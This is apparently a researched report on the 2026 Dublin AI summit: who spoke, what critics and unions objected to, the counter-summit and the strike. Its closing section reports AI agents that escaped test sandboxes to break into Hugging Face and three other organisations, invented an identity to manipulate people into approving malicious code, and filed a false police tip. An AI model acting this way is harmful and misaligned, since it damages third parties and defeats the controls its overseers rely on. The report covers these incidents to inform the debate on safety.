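Publicity just before the summit still emphasised leaders. Anglo Celt's *International AI Summit in Dublin* (2026), published in a regional newspaper on 13 October, described the summit as one of the year's most significant European gatherings of "AI leaders and policymakers". On the day, the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, urged critics to focus on the positives but also announced a new forum on AI's effects on the workplace, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). By announcing the forum, he at least acknowledged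 that the subject needed more discussion than one short session could provide.

### The academics' letter on the presidency

A separate dispute over the Irish presidency concerned some of the same ministers and companies. On 9 July, academics including Shoshana Zuboff and Mariana Mazzucato had published an open letter calling for Ireland to step aside from digital and tax files, citing "insurmountable conflicts of interest". The Financial Times printed the letter the next day. McCarthy, in *Reality check for Ireland’s EU presidency turn*, called it a significant reality check after press coverage that had treated the presidency as a national achievement.

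Ireland kept the chair, and Martin insisted that it would be an "honest broker". Dempsey and Marchese (2026) write in *The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union* that the number of signatories was approaching a hundred by August. They asked Ireland to welcome scrutiny, with stronger disclosure requirements and safeguards against conflicts of interest. They also proposed that the European Parliament set up a committee to follow the Digital Omnibus negotiations and take testimony from regulators, companies and independent experts.

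The summit is connected to Dempsey and Marchese's complaint by the issue of access. They had objected to a dinner at the US ambassador's Dublin residence where Burke met Meta executives, reportedly to discuss "the digital agenda for Ireland's EU presidency". Three months later, while Ireland was still chairing the Omnibus talks, Burke was a host of the summit and Meta was on one of its panels. Dempsey and Marchese did not mention the summit, however, and the academics had not asked for places on its programme. There is no sign that the organisers left academics off the stage because of the letter.

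Dempsey and Marchese argued that officials should treat the appearance of a conflict of interest much like an actual one, because both damage public trust. That standard is demanding for a presidency because it has good reasons to talk to companies that new laws would affect. Dempsey and Marchese also conceded that no democracy can shut out corporate lobbying completely. Disclosure is less demanding, and the Department could have gone some way towards it by publishing the summit's guest list, even without changing any speakers.

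## The agenda and the speakers

The summit was a single day of speeches and panels, starting at 09:00 on a stage with seats all around it. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU published the agenda on its website, where people without an invitation could also watch a live stream. Carolan counted 45 speaking slots on the agenda and found that executives of companies or business groups held 37 of them, or 82%.

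### The programme

The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, opened the summit with Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, gave the morning's keynote. The table lists the sessions that Carolan described, based on the agenda or on attending them.

| Session | Format | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Addresses | Micheál Martin, Henna Virkkunen |
| Morning keynote | Speech, introduced by Niamh Smyth | Brad Smith of Microsoft |
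| Discussion among European corporate leaders | Panel, chaired by Mairead McGuinness | Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson, among others |
| "AI Transforming Health: From Discovery to Patient Care" | Panel | Johnson & Johnson, Novartis, Sanofi, Nuritas |
| "The Changing World of Work" | Ten-minute shared slot | The CWU and Technology Ireland |

Google and OpenAI also had prominent slots. The summit website listed Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, as the company's speaker. Other panels included speakers from Meta, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, Amazon, AMD and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Stripe, the German software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral were also represented on panels.

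Eight slots went to people from outside business. Three were for European commissioners, including Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, but Carolan did not name the third. Four were for the Taoiseach and three other Irish ministers, two of whom were presumably the summit's other hosts, Peter Burke and Niamh Smyth. Besides introducing Smith, Smyth gave a speech that morning, according to Anglo Celt's *Ireland building an ‘AI-ready nation’* (2026). The remaining slot was for the CWU representative, whom the organisers had added in the final weeks.

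McGuinness, a former EU commissioner for financial stability, asked the corporate leaders, among other things, what kind of regulation Europe should pursue. Of the sessions in the table, this one came closest to the discussion of regulation that IHREC had requested, but the people answering her were executives whose companies have to follow the rules, not experts on rights.

The programme also included both the Commission and companies that had just joined a voluntary safety accord in Washington. In September, Virkkunen had said the Commission would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite American resistance. The White House preferred the voluntary accord, which it announced with six American AI and chip companies. Five of the six had speakers in Dublin, according to Carolan.

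### The company speakers

By 10 September the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU had put 22 company speakers on the summit's website. They are grouped here by what their companies do:

| Field | Speakers |
|---|---|
| AI models and tools | Sarah Friar, chief financial officer, OpenAI; Jarek Kutylowski, founder and chief executive, DeepL; Dorothy Creaven, co-founder and chief operating officer, Jentic |
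| Business software and computing | Brad Smith, vice chair and president, Microsoft; Philipp Herzig, chief technology officer, SAP; Robin Washington, president and chief operating and financial officer, Salesforce; Amit Zavery, president, chief product officer and chief operating officer, ServiceNow; Joanne Wright, senior vice-president for transformation and operations, IBM |
| Chips and quantum computing | Cristiano Amon, president and chief executive, Qualcomm; Robin Colwell, senior vice-president of government affairs, Intel; Vincent Roche, chief executive and chair, Analog Devices; Jason Lynch, chief executive, Equal1 |
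| Networks | Francine Katsoudas, chief people, policy and purpose officer, Cisco; Jenny Lindqvist, head of cloud software and services, Ericsson |
| Payments and financial software | Eileen O'Mara, vice chair, Stripe; Niall Twomey, chief information officer, Fenergo |
| Health | Donal O'Shea, founder and chief executive, Deciphex; Sid Thekkepat, global head of enterprise AI and "Reimagining Work", Novartis |
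| Food, retail, aviation and engineering | Edmond Scanlon, chief executive, Kerry Group; Robert Gentz, co-founder and co-chief executive, Zalando; Eddie Wilson, chief executive, Ryanair; Eoin Vaughan, chief executive, Mercury Engineering |

Nine of the 22 were chief executives or co-chief executives, though none of them ran one of the companies best known for AI models. Intel sent its head of government affairs.

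The website and Carolan's two articles together identify 34 organisations with business speakers. Sixteen are American, nine are Irish and eight come from elsewhere in Europe. The other is Stripe, which has Irish founders and head offices in both Ireland and the United States. There were therefore at least as many European companies, including Irish ones, as American ones. But Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which are all American, got the most prominent places.

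The difference matters because a single percentage for industry combines companies that wanted different things from Europe. Mistral and SAP could win business from Google, Amazon and Microsoft if European governments favoured European suppliers.

It also hides the difference between companies that sell AI and companies that use it. Only about a quarter of the companies were mainly users, such as Ryanair, Kerry Group and the drug makers, which is a surprisingly small share for a summit about applied AI. The rest supplied models, software, chips or other technology. An airline that has tried an AI system can tell other firms whether it was worth the money, while the supplier has a reason to recommend it.

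### Gaps in the programme's own themes

The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU promised practical examples from healthcare, manufacturing, food production, engineering and public services. Siemens was a natural speaker on manufacturing, Kerry Group on food production and Mercury Engineering on engineering, and healthcare had its own panel. None of the eight speakers from outside business came from a hospital, school, local council or state agency, which left ministers, or companies that sell to the state, to talk about AI in public services.

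Energy was another gap, although it was part of the infrastructure theme. Five chip companies had speakers, but none of the 34 organisations is an energy supplier or an electricity grid operator. The closest was probably Mercury Engineering, a contractor that builds data centres. Data centres use a large share of Ireland's electricity, so suppliers and grid operators would have had plenty to discuss.

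### The health panel

The choice of speakers could narrow a subject. The panel "AI Transforming Health: From Discovery to Patient Care", for example, had speakers from the large pharmaceutical companies Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and Sanofi, and from Nuritas, an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins). Carolan pointed out that the panel included no health authority and nobody to represent patients.

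These companies were a good choice for the first half of the title. Drug discovery involves searching a huge number of possible molecules for the few worth testing in a laboratory, and AI can shorten the search. Pharmaceutical companies do much of this work and know where it succeeds.

Patient care raises other problems. A hospital that wants to use an AI system to look for tumours in scans has to decide whether the system works on its own patients. A doctor has to decide what to do when the system disagrees with a colleague, and the patient may want to be told that software was involved. Ireland's health service, the HSE, has direct experience of these problems, which drug companies mostly lack, and it had its own AI strategy to discuss.

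The panel's make-up also mattered for the Digital Omnibus, which bears on whether coded patient records still count as personal data. Pharmaceutical research depends on these records, so the companies on the panel had an interest in the question. Patients' interests may differ from the companies', but no one on the panel represented patients, whether or not the panel discussed the issue.

The organisers had at least one other option among their own speakers, the founder of the Irish company Deciphex, who was on the September list. Deciphex makes software for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. That work is closer to patient care than the main business of any of the four companies on the panel. But Deciphex would have been a fifth company, and the panel would still have lacked a patient or a health authority.

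### How far to trust the 82%

Carolan's count measures places on the programme, not speaking time, so Smith's keynote and the CWU representative's share of a ten-minute session each count as one slot. Counting minutes could move the business share in either direction, because the keynotes would raise it and the opening addresses by Martin and Virkkunen would lower it. The CWU's share would almost certainly be smaller. One slot in 45 is 2.2%, but five minutes in, say, six hours of speeches and panels would be 1.4%.

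The count also seems to leave out moderators. McGuinness chaired a panel, but she was no longer a commissioner and does not fit any of the categories of the other eight slots. The omission matters because moderators choose the questions and can press a speaker who avoids one. Including moderators from politics or journalism would lower the 82% business share, but it would take 29 of them to bring it down to half, so business dominated the stage whether or not moderators are counted.

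The critics' complaint is easier to judge if the organisers' slots are set aside. The Irish government and the Commission, which were running the event, had seven of the 45 slots. Of the 38 that went to outside invitees, business had 37 and the trade unionist had one. There were no civil society organisations on the agenda and no academics among the listed speakers.

As a partial check, the September website named 27 people, including the three hosts, and 22 of them (81%) came from companies. The total had risen by 18 in the October agenda. If each person had one slot and nobody dropped out, the additions were a commissioner, a minister, the trade unionist and 15 more people from business. Carolan's articles account for 12 of those 15, one each from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic, AMD, Mistral, Siemens, Johnson & Johnson, Sanofi, Nuritas and Technology Ireland.

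The organisers were still filling a large part of the programme while unions and members of the Oireachtas were objecting to it. They had room for the CWU and more than a dozen extra business speakers, and the balance hardly changed, so it is hard to argue that the critics simply asked too late.

Smyth saw the agenda differently. The day before the summit, Anglo Celt reported her view that every session reflected what she was hearing every day. That may well be true, since her job combines AI with trade promotion and she probably hears more from companies than from patients or researchers.

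### The promised guests

In March the Department had promised heads of government, chief executives, investors, innovators and academics. The chief executives came, and the founders of DeepL and Deciphex would count as innovators under most definitions, although the term is too vague to check.

Martin, the host, was the only head of government on the agenda, and it included no academics. Whether it included investors is less certain, because Carolan's category of companies and business groups could include an investment firm. None of the 34 identified organisations is an investment firm, so investors could have filled at most a few slots.

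According to the final description on the event page of the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, speakers would come from "regulation" and "research" as well as government and industry. The European Commission partly represented regulation, since it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. But no Irish regulator had a slot, not even the Data Protection Commission, although the summit was meant, under the national strategy, to present Ireland as a regulatory hub.

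Some of the missing guests may have been in the audience, since the government had promised only that they would take part. The EU's Digital Diplomacy Network, which brings together the member states' digital ambassadors, was due to meet in Dublin the next day, so officials from other countries probably attended. The audience looked to Carolan like mostly middle-aged policy professionals.

### The exhibition

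The Innovation Spotlight, an exhibition beside the stage, was open to a wider range of organisations. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment described it as a central feature of the summit, with AI products for public and private use from "Ireland, Europe and beyond". Carolan saw robots, Meta's smart glasses and racks of quantum computing equipment there.

At least one research body, the Tyndall National Institute at University College Cork, took part. It announced that its Advanced Packaging Group would be at booth D2. Advanced packaging means joining several chips closely together so that they work as one, and manufacturers use it for the most powerful AI chips. The subject belonged to the summit's infrastructure theme, but no academic was listed to discuss it on stage.

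For small Irish firms, the exhibition was probably more useful than the speeches. Smyth hoped they would learn how to benefit from AI, and Anglo Celt reported that businesses would be able to meet some of the largest AI developers and find out about funding from Enterprise Ireland. A few young Irish technology companies also appeared on stage, among them Jentic, Equal1, Deciphex and Nuritas. Most small firms that might want to adopt AI had no AI product to exhibit, so they could attend only if the organisers invited them.

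## The counter-summit, the protest and the strike, 10 to 14 October

The summit's critics held their own conference the weekend before it. On the morning of 14 October, delegates entering the RDS passed a protest about the summit and a picket line of public employees who were on a national strike over pay.

### The Workers' AI Counter Summit

The CWU's branch for technology workers, the Digital and Techworker Alliance (DATA), hosted the Workers' AI Counter Summit on 10 and 11 October at the union's head office in Dublin. Both union members and the public could register, whereas the government's summit at the RDS was by invitation only. The branch had invited proposals for workshops, research, music and films, and the CWU extended the deadline from 1 to 15 September. Both the branch's website and the union's letter to members gave the date of the government's summit as 16 October instead of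 14 October.

The event's slogan was "Workers Against Slopaganda", which combines "propaganda" with "slop", a common word for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. According to Irish Tech News' *Workers Against Slopaganda, Workers’ AI Counter-Summit*, the union wanted to answer what it called the "wild claims and hype-manufacturing" of the technology sector and policymakers.

The union had told its members that the purpose was "not to oppose technology". The branch went a little further on its own page, DATA Ireland's *AI Counter Summit* (2026), where it also wanted to make room for people who refuse products they consider harmful to society. The two positions are compatible, because a union can accept AI in general and still want its members to be able to turn down a particular system, such as one that scores their work from their keystrokes.

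The branch announced these speakers, among others:

| Speaker | Background | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Marx | Technology writer and host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* | The growing power of the big technology companies' data centres, the topic of Marx's forthcoming book |
| Abeba Birhane | Cognitive scientist, director of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin | Data workers, the people whose often invisible labour AI systems depend on |
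| Sonia Fereidooni | PhD candidate at Cambridge and member of United Tech and Allied Workers, a British union | The union drive at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory |
| Layla Wade | Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power | Organising against "AI hype" |
| Misa Norigami | Researcher at SOMO, a group that investigates multinational companies | Effects of the AI boom on human rights, society and the environment |

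Marx, Birhane, Fereidooni and Wade were also due to sit on a panel called "Organising Against the AI Hype". Norigami was on a civil society panel about "recentering fundamental rights and people's voices in AI governance", which was close to the session IHREC had spent months asking the government to hold. The official summit had no academics on stage, although Birhane runs a research lab on AI accountability in Dublin.

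Fionnuala Ní Bhrógáin, the CWU's head of organising, said the event would show that there were "two sides to the AI story". The counter-summit mostly presented one side, as did the government's summit. None of the five speakers in the table came from an employer or a company that sells AI, so workers would not have heard from them why a firm might gain from a new system. The union could reply that the companies would soon have a whole day at the RDS to make that case.

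Ní Bhrógáin also objected to people calling AI "inevitable", or saying that it is happening and "we have to deal with it", because in her view this leaves out the people who make the decisions. Her argument is persuasive for a single workplace. Managers at an Irish bank or telephone company decide whether to use AI models to replace staff, to help them or to monitor them, even if they can't do much about how capable the models become. The argument is less persuasive for a country as a whole, since an Irish firm that turns down a useful system may lose business to a foreign one that adopts it.

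When the CWU announced the event, its deputy general secretary, Ian McArdle, said that "token representation would be insufficient" at the government's summit. The summit's organisers later gave the union a short shared slot, which was hardly more than token.

The organisers do not appear to have published an attendance figure. *In Dublin, tech workers raise concerns about AI* (Rubin, 2026) covered the event for the American public radio network NPR on 19 October. Rubin described Dublin as a longtime hub for American technology companies, where workers had met to discuss their concerns about AI at work and in everyday life.

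### The job losses at Meta and Covalen

Many of those concerns were about redundancies that had already begun. In the spring, Meta emailed around 350 of its 1,800 employees in Ireland at four in the morning to say that their jobs were "potentially impacted", according to RTÉ's *Big fears in Big Tech sector over Artificial Intelligence job losses* (2026). That was almost a fifth of its Irish staff, about twice the 10% it was cutting worldwide. If all 350 left, Meta would have fewer than 1,500 people in Ireland, half as many as four years earlier.

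Meta openly linked the changes to AI. It planned to remove management roles and move 7,000 employees worldwide to new AI work. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in January that one very talented person could now complete projects that used to need a big team.

Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, told Meta's workers that "the Government will have your back". He offered them support in finding new jobs and said the wider economy needed their skills. But the CWU wanted a say in how companies introduce AI before anyone loses a job. At the union's conference that spring, its general secretary, Seán McDonagh, dismissed the government's assurance that it was monitoring AI's effects on employment, saying the time for monitoring had "well passed".

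Covalen, a contractor in the Dublin suburb of Sandyford, mattered even more to the counter-summit because the DATA branch had members there. Its employees moderate content for Meta, which means they review posts that may break the rules, many of them distressing, and decide what should happen to them. RTÉ reported that some had also worked on an AI development project. Moderators' decisions are useful for training AI because each one pairs a post with a correct answer. A system that learns from enough of these pairs can judge new posts by itself, and the company then needs fewer moderators.

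Accounts differ on how many jobs are at risk at Covalen. Golden wrote in *Irish tech workers at Meta and Covalen can turn to unions*, an opinion piece for the Irish Examiner, that more than 700 employees were facing redundancy, "mostly due to AI". Sinéad Gibney, the Social Democrats TD whose constituency includes some of the workers, said in the party's *Tech workers must be provided with security of tenure* that 400 could be out of work by the end of the year. Gibney was speaking as a strike approached, so the lower figure may describe an earlier stage of the redundancies.

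DATA members at Covalen went on strike in January and again in May, and also protested outside Leinster House, the seat of the Irish parliament. They wanted the company to negotiate formally with their union and to deal with the representatives they had elected. In an open letter, Covalen workers wrote that the situation "was not created by workers". They said they had met their targets and moved between projects whenever the company required it.

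Covalen could refuse to negotiate because private employers in Ireland have no duty to recognise a union, though employees may join one. In Britain, a union with enough support at a company can apply to a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, for statutory recognition. Some of Meta's British employees were trying to recruit enough colleagues to do this. McArdle and McDonagh called the Irish rule an "employer veto", and ending it was the union's main political demand.

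That explains why so much of the counter-summit's programme was about collective bargaining. Without recognition, a union can ask a company how an AI system will affect the union's members, but the company need not answer. Some Irish employers negotiate voluntarily, as Bank of Ireland had done with the Financial Services Union. The Covalen workers had no such agreement, and two rounds of strikes had apparently not won them one.

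Golden also proposed narrower rights for workers: notice before a company introduces AI, a chance to learn how to use it, retraining if they lose their jobs, and the right to refuse to train the AI that will replace them. The last would be difficult to apply at a company like Covalen, because a moderator who declines to join an AI project still makes decisions every day that could serve as training data. Refusing to train the system might mean refusing to do the job at all. Bargaining over what the company may do with those decisions looks more practical.

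Meta's own employees had a similar problem. According to Golden, the company announced in April that it would track what they typed, where they clicked and what they saw on their screens to train its AI models. American employees started a petition questioning the company's motives. Golden argued that such surveillance would probably break EU data protection law, but that employees without a union would find it harder to enforce their rights.

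### How much of this was AI?

Some people doubted that AI had caused the job losses. Technology companies hired heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic, when demand for online services rose, and many later found that they had too many staff. Some analysts suspect that firms now blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice called "AI washing". Sam Altman of OpenAI, which sells AI, said that some AI washing was happening alongside "some real displacement by AI".

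The Irish employment figures are consistent with both explanations. The information and communication sector lost 20,300 jobs, or 10.7%, in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But Dermot O'Leary, chief economist at the stockbroker Goodbody, pointed out to RTÉ that the sector had grown from around 130,000 employees at the start of the pandemic to a peak of nearly 190,000, and that after the fall it still had about a third more than before Covid.

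The best-known layoffs account for little of the decline. RTÉ reported that about 350 Irish jobs were at risk at Meta, 450 at Amazon over two rounds and 150 at the cloud computing company Oracle. Adding Golden's figure of 700 at Covalen brings the total to roughly 1,650, less than a tenth of the jobs the sector had lost, and Meta's cuts came too late to be counted in that loss. Computer programming and consultancy lost 16,200 jobs, most of the fall. That fits the idea that AI, which is good at programming, is displacing people, but one would also expect cuts in programming after a hiring boom.

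A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI computing, whether or not software can do the work. Oracle was laying off thousands of employees while it increased its spending on AI, and Golden wrote that Meta planned to spend $600 billion on data centres by 2028. Retraining looks less promising in such cases, because the problem is the company's budget rather than an outdated skill.

Covalen is the clearest of these cases. Meta had said publicly that it wanted to rely less on outside contractors and more on its own AI systems, and Covalen's moderators had helped train Meta's AI tools. The cuts among Meta's direct employees are more ambiguous, because the company had been shrinking in Ireland for several years.

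In the spring, the Economic and Social Research Institute, an Irish research body, and the Department of Finance estimated that AI could displace almost 200,000 Irish jobs, around 7% of the total, in the short to medium term. They expected customer service clerks, clerical workers, and information and communications technicians to be among the most exposed. In the long run they expected AI to raise productivity and living standards and create new jobs, which is broadly the government's case for wider adoption. The counter-summit's organisers were more concerned with what would happen to people before those benefits arrived.

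### The protest outside the RDS

The protest on 14 October had different organisers and a wider range of causes. A week earlier, *Protest to take place at International AI Summit in Dublin next week*, by Lily Casey (2026) in the music magazine Hot Press, named three of the groups that planned to take part: the socialist party People Before Profit and the campaign groups Your Tech = Their Deaths and Pals for Palestine Ireland.

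Placards at the protest were about the environmental, social and military effects of AI, according to Carolan, who attended the summit. The protesters and the CWU were among those who criticised the summit for having too few independent or critical voices. But a better agreement between employers and unions would not settle most of the issues the protesters raised.

The groups' names suggest that the military issue was important to them. Campaigners for the Palestinian cause object to technology companies that supply cloud computing and AI to Israel, some of which had speakers at the RDS. The issue had also come up at the counter-summit, at least through its choice of speakers. Fereidooni belongs to No Tech for Apartheid, which campaigns against Google's and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Both companies were on the Irish government's programme for the summit.

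Golden cites Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, as an example of what pressure over military work can achieve. Google employees signed an open letter against the programme, and Golden writes that Google then agreed not to seek further contracts with the Pentagon. This overstates the concession, because Google let the Maven contract lapse but kept working with the American military in other areas. Still, the employees had leverage that protesters outside a conference do not, because Google needed them to do the work.

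The environmental placards touched on a more local issue, the growing opposition to Ireland's data centres. On 7 November demonstrators gathered in Dublin for what The Irish Times called the first national protest against data centres (*‘They are tearing communities apart’*, 2026).

The protest at the RDS was probably small. Carolan described "a cluster of protesters", which would be an odd phrase for a crowd of several hundred, and gave no number. She mentioned no arrests or clashes. Delegates went through two layers of security and identity checks, and she found the atmosphere inside friendly and professional.

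Neither the government nor the companies seem to have directly answered the protesters' points about military use or the environment. The Taoiseach came closest that day, with general advice to critics to focus on the positives of AI. That is a reasonable response to someone who thinks AI has no benefits, but it doesn't address an objection to a particular military contract.

### The public-sector strike

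The picket that delegates passed was part of a nationwide public-sector strike on 14 October. More than 300,000 workers went on strike, according to The Irish Times' *Disruption to public services expected as more than 300,000 workers begin strike* (2026). Roughly one in ten workers in Ireland was due to be on strike, based on the forecast on AI, which equated 200,000 jobs with about 7% of Irish employment. The Irish Times' *What services will be affected by the public sector strike* (2026) called it the biggest industrial action of its kind since 2009.

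The strike was about pay. Talks on a new agreement had been stalled since June, while prices rose 4.1% in the year to September, the fastest rate since January 2024. Housing costs were up 9.5% and transport 7.5%. These figures come from an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Irish public sector workers strike, leading to school closures* (2026), in which workers and their union leaders talk about the cost of living, not AI. Conor Carroll, a hospital porter on a picket line south of Dublin, said people felt the price rises every time they went to the supermarket.

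The Irish Times' *‘My pay hasn’t gone up’* (2026) reported that teachers, health workers and civil servants at parks and tourist attractions gave much the same reasons on other picket lines.

The dispute had been building for weeks:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Pay talks stall |
| 30 September | Workers across much of the public service begin a work-to-rule, doing only what their contracts require |
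| 5 October | Leaders of the four largest public service unions meet to consider escalation, and plans go ahead for a second strike day that would close almost all schools |
| 12 October | Unions have turned down an invitation to talks from Jack Chambers, the minister responsible for public spending |
| 14 October | One-day national strike |

*Almost all schools to close for second day in coming weeks* (The Irish Times, 2026) gives the details of the work-to-rule and the second strike. *Schools and hospitals to be hit* (Jess Casey, 2026) reports the failed invitation.

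Some people were involved in both the pay dispute and the argument about AI. Kevin Callinan, who leads Fórsa, the main public employees' union, had earlier criticised the health service's AI strategy. But on the day of the strike he spoke about the cost of living and "a breach of trust" by the Department of Public Expenditure. There is no sign that the unions chose 14 October because of the summit.

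The strike's overlap with the summit was obvious beforehand, and on 9 October *Dublin AI summit ‘will not be affected by industrial action’* (Hosford, 2026) reported an assurance to that effect. This proved mostly right, as the summit went ahead and delegates could get in, though they had to pass the picket. Carolan wrote that strikers were picketing public buildings within earshot of the RDS, so the picket may well have been there because of a neighbouring workplace rather than the summit.

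The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, left soon after the opening addresses. Carolan thought he had probably left because of domestic politics, which the strike dominated that day. The strike caused much more disruption outside Dublin's conference halls. Most schools, colleges and universities closed, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

The government had tried to prevent the strike by pointing to an extra €1.2 billion for public-sector pay. On the day, Martin said that the budget had laid "a very strong foundation" for talks and that he was open to acting as an "honest broker", an unusual offer given that his government was a party to the dispute. He had used the same phrase about Ireland's role in the EU, and critics had doubted that Ireland could play that role too.

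The two sides reached a pay agreement in November and the unions called off further strikes, according to headlines listed in *Gardaí Confrontation at Palestine Protest During EU Summit, Public Order Unit Called* (2026) in The University Times, Trinity College's student newspaper. A postgraduate workers' group protested against the deal under the slogan "We Deserve a Living Wage".

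## What was said on stage on 14 October

The summit's theme was competitiveness, but two of its best-known speakers warned about AI systems that had broken into other people's computers. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called these incidents "early warning shots". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said 2026 had been a "sobering year". The politicians talked more about getting people to use AI, although the EU commissioners also worried about the public losing trust in it.

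### Adoption and trust

In his opening address, the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, argued that Ireland should take up what AI offers but keep its values, The Irish Times reported. He had gone further in June, when he said in a statement from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment that Europe could lead the world in responsible AI by combining innovation with "democratic values and public trust". This implies that values help European companies compete. There is not much evidence for that yet, since the companies with the strongest models are American.

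Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, followed with her vision of Europe as the "AI continent", a phrase from the Commission's 2025 action plan. According to Carolan, Virkkunen highlighted EU investment in infrastructure such as AI factories. She finished with "Digging", a poem in which Seamus Heaney compares his pen with the spades his father and grandfather used on the land. She said that every generation needs its tools and that this generation's will be AI.

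Carolan objected that Virkkunen had left out the poem's darker side, in which the pen sits in the poet's hand like a gun. The comparison also has a more practical weakness, because a spade does nothing until somebody picks it up, whereas the AI agents that worried Hassabis and Smith carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Virkkunen said that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermined trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, argued that AI could be of real value only if the public trusted it, and that citizens, companies and public bodies would stop using it if they lost that trust.

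McGrath's argument is plausible, but the Irish figures do not settle it. In September Microsoft estimated that 49.9% of working-age people in Ireland used AI, the highest share in Europe and the third highest in the world (NewsIreland.EU, *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands*, 2026). Microsoft sells AI, and its report covered the second quarter, before the worst incidents became public in July. The figure also measures use, and people may well use a system they distrust if their employer expects it.

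Two other Irish ministers, Niamh Smyth and Peter Burke, were also hosts. Carolan mentioned that Smyth introduced Smith's keynote, but quoted neither of them.

### The incidents behind the warnings

Hassabis said AI had entered the age of agents over the past year. Agents can act, which makes them more useful than chatbots but also means their mistakes can do more damage. 刘 (2026) described the incidents behind Hassabis's warning in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

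OpenAI disclosed the first incident in July. It had been testing an agent's hacking skills internally, with security controls meant to keep the agent off the internet. The agent got past the controls and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It reached a limited amount of non-public data.

Anthropic reported three similar cases the same month, after reviewing the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and entered the real systems of three organisations without permission. A model had also invented an online identity and tried to manipulate people into approving malicious code.

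The latest case was four days old when the summit opened. Anthropic had asked Claude to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out certain actions but did not mention filling in forms. One was a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders, where Claude submitted a false tip saying it might have information about a case. The website's spam filter blocked the message, so no detective acted on it.

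The Philadelphia case differs from OpenAI's because Claude did something harmful that nobody had thought to forbid, whereas OpenAI's agent defeated a technical barrier. Better security would help prevent failures like the OpenAI agent's, but it wouldn't help much with failures like Claude's, because no list of instructions can cover every form on the internet.

Hassabis thought the incidents had not been major, because today's systems "aren't that powerful yet". The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) quotes him as saying that this could change next year or in the next couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems. 刘 added that the cases did not prove that AI could already launch attacks beyond anyone's control, since many had happened only in tests.

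Both points are fair, but Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had not agreed to take part in a test, so for them these were real break-ins. Hassabis's forecast is also hard to check because he did not define "major incident".

He was also talking about his competitors, because the models that had escaped came from other companies, not Google. That made the warning easier for him to give than it would have been for an executive from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies had speakers in Dublin, but neither 刘 nor The News International quoted them. OpenAI's listed speaker was Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, who would not usually be the person to explain a failed security test.

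The reports don't quote Eileen O'Mara of Stripe either, although her company had a direct interest in the subject. In 2025 Stripe and OpenAI developed a technical standard that lets AI agents buy things for customers, and few people will give an agent their money if they think it might do something they never asked for.

### What Hassabis and Smith proposed

In his most concrete proposal, Hassabis said new models should probably first be tested in closed environments with no internet connection, according to La Nación's *Líder de Google DeepMind advierte que agentes de IA podrían provocar incidentes*, which carried a report by the news agency AFP. OpenAI had relied on controls that blocked internet access, and its agent found a way around them. Computers with no connection at all would not need such controls.

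Offline testing might have caught the Philadelphia problem too. Anthropic could have copied the web pages into a closed environment, where Claude's false tip would not have reached anyone. But no copy is as large or as messy as the real internet, so some bad behaviour would still appear only after a model went online. Hassabis proposed offline tests as a first step.

He also wanted AI companies to borrow from biology and the nuclear industry. The Irish Times took its headline, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026), from the nuclear comparison. The obvious parallels are laboratory containment levels for dangerous microbes and outside inspections of nuclear plants. The comparison is limited because a model is a computer file. A thief can copy it, unlike a reactor, and an inspector may not know how many copies exist.

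For the longer term, Hassabis proposed certification to standards set by an international body, with checks that would be "proportionate with the risks" and change quickly as the technology developed. Updating the checks that quickly would be hard through ordinary EU legislation. Even the recent amendment to the AI Act, which mostly postponed deadlines, took seven months. A standards body could move faster, but it would have to be given authority over companies in the United States and China.

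Smith's main proposal was the "safety brake", a built-in way to stop or at least slow an AI system. He thought this mattered most where AI controls critical infrastructure, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). For example, an electricity company that uses AI to balance its grid should be able to switch the AI off and return control to its engineers without causing a blackout.

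It is less clear who would control the emergency brake. The News International's report says users would, while *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) describes a brake for developers. A user such as the electricity company can stop the system it runs, but only the developer can stop a faulty model for every customer at once.

Either kind of brake works only if somebody notices the problem in time. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reading old records, too late to stop them. A brake therefore needs good monitoring. Smith also asked for companies to report incidents, which would help everyone else know what to look for.

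As she arrived at the summit, Virkkunen told reporters that global competition was so intense that none of the companies seemed to be spending enough time and money on testing their models. "They must be able to control these systems," she said, according to an AFP report published in Spanish by La Nación. If she is right, voluntary promises are unlikely to be enough, because a company that spends an extra month on tests gives its rivals a month's lead. A rule that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage.

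### What kind of regulation?

None of these speakers opposed regulation. "No company or technology should be above the law," Smith said, and he told his own industry to get over its allergy to regulation. He wanted sensible, balanced laws written with innovation in mind. Hassabis also asked for a balance between regulation and opportunity.

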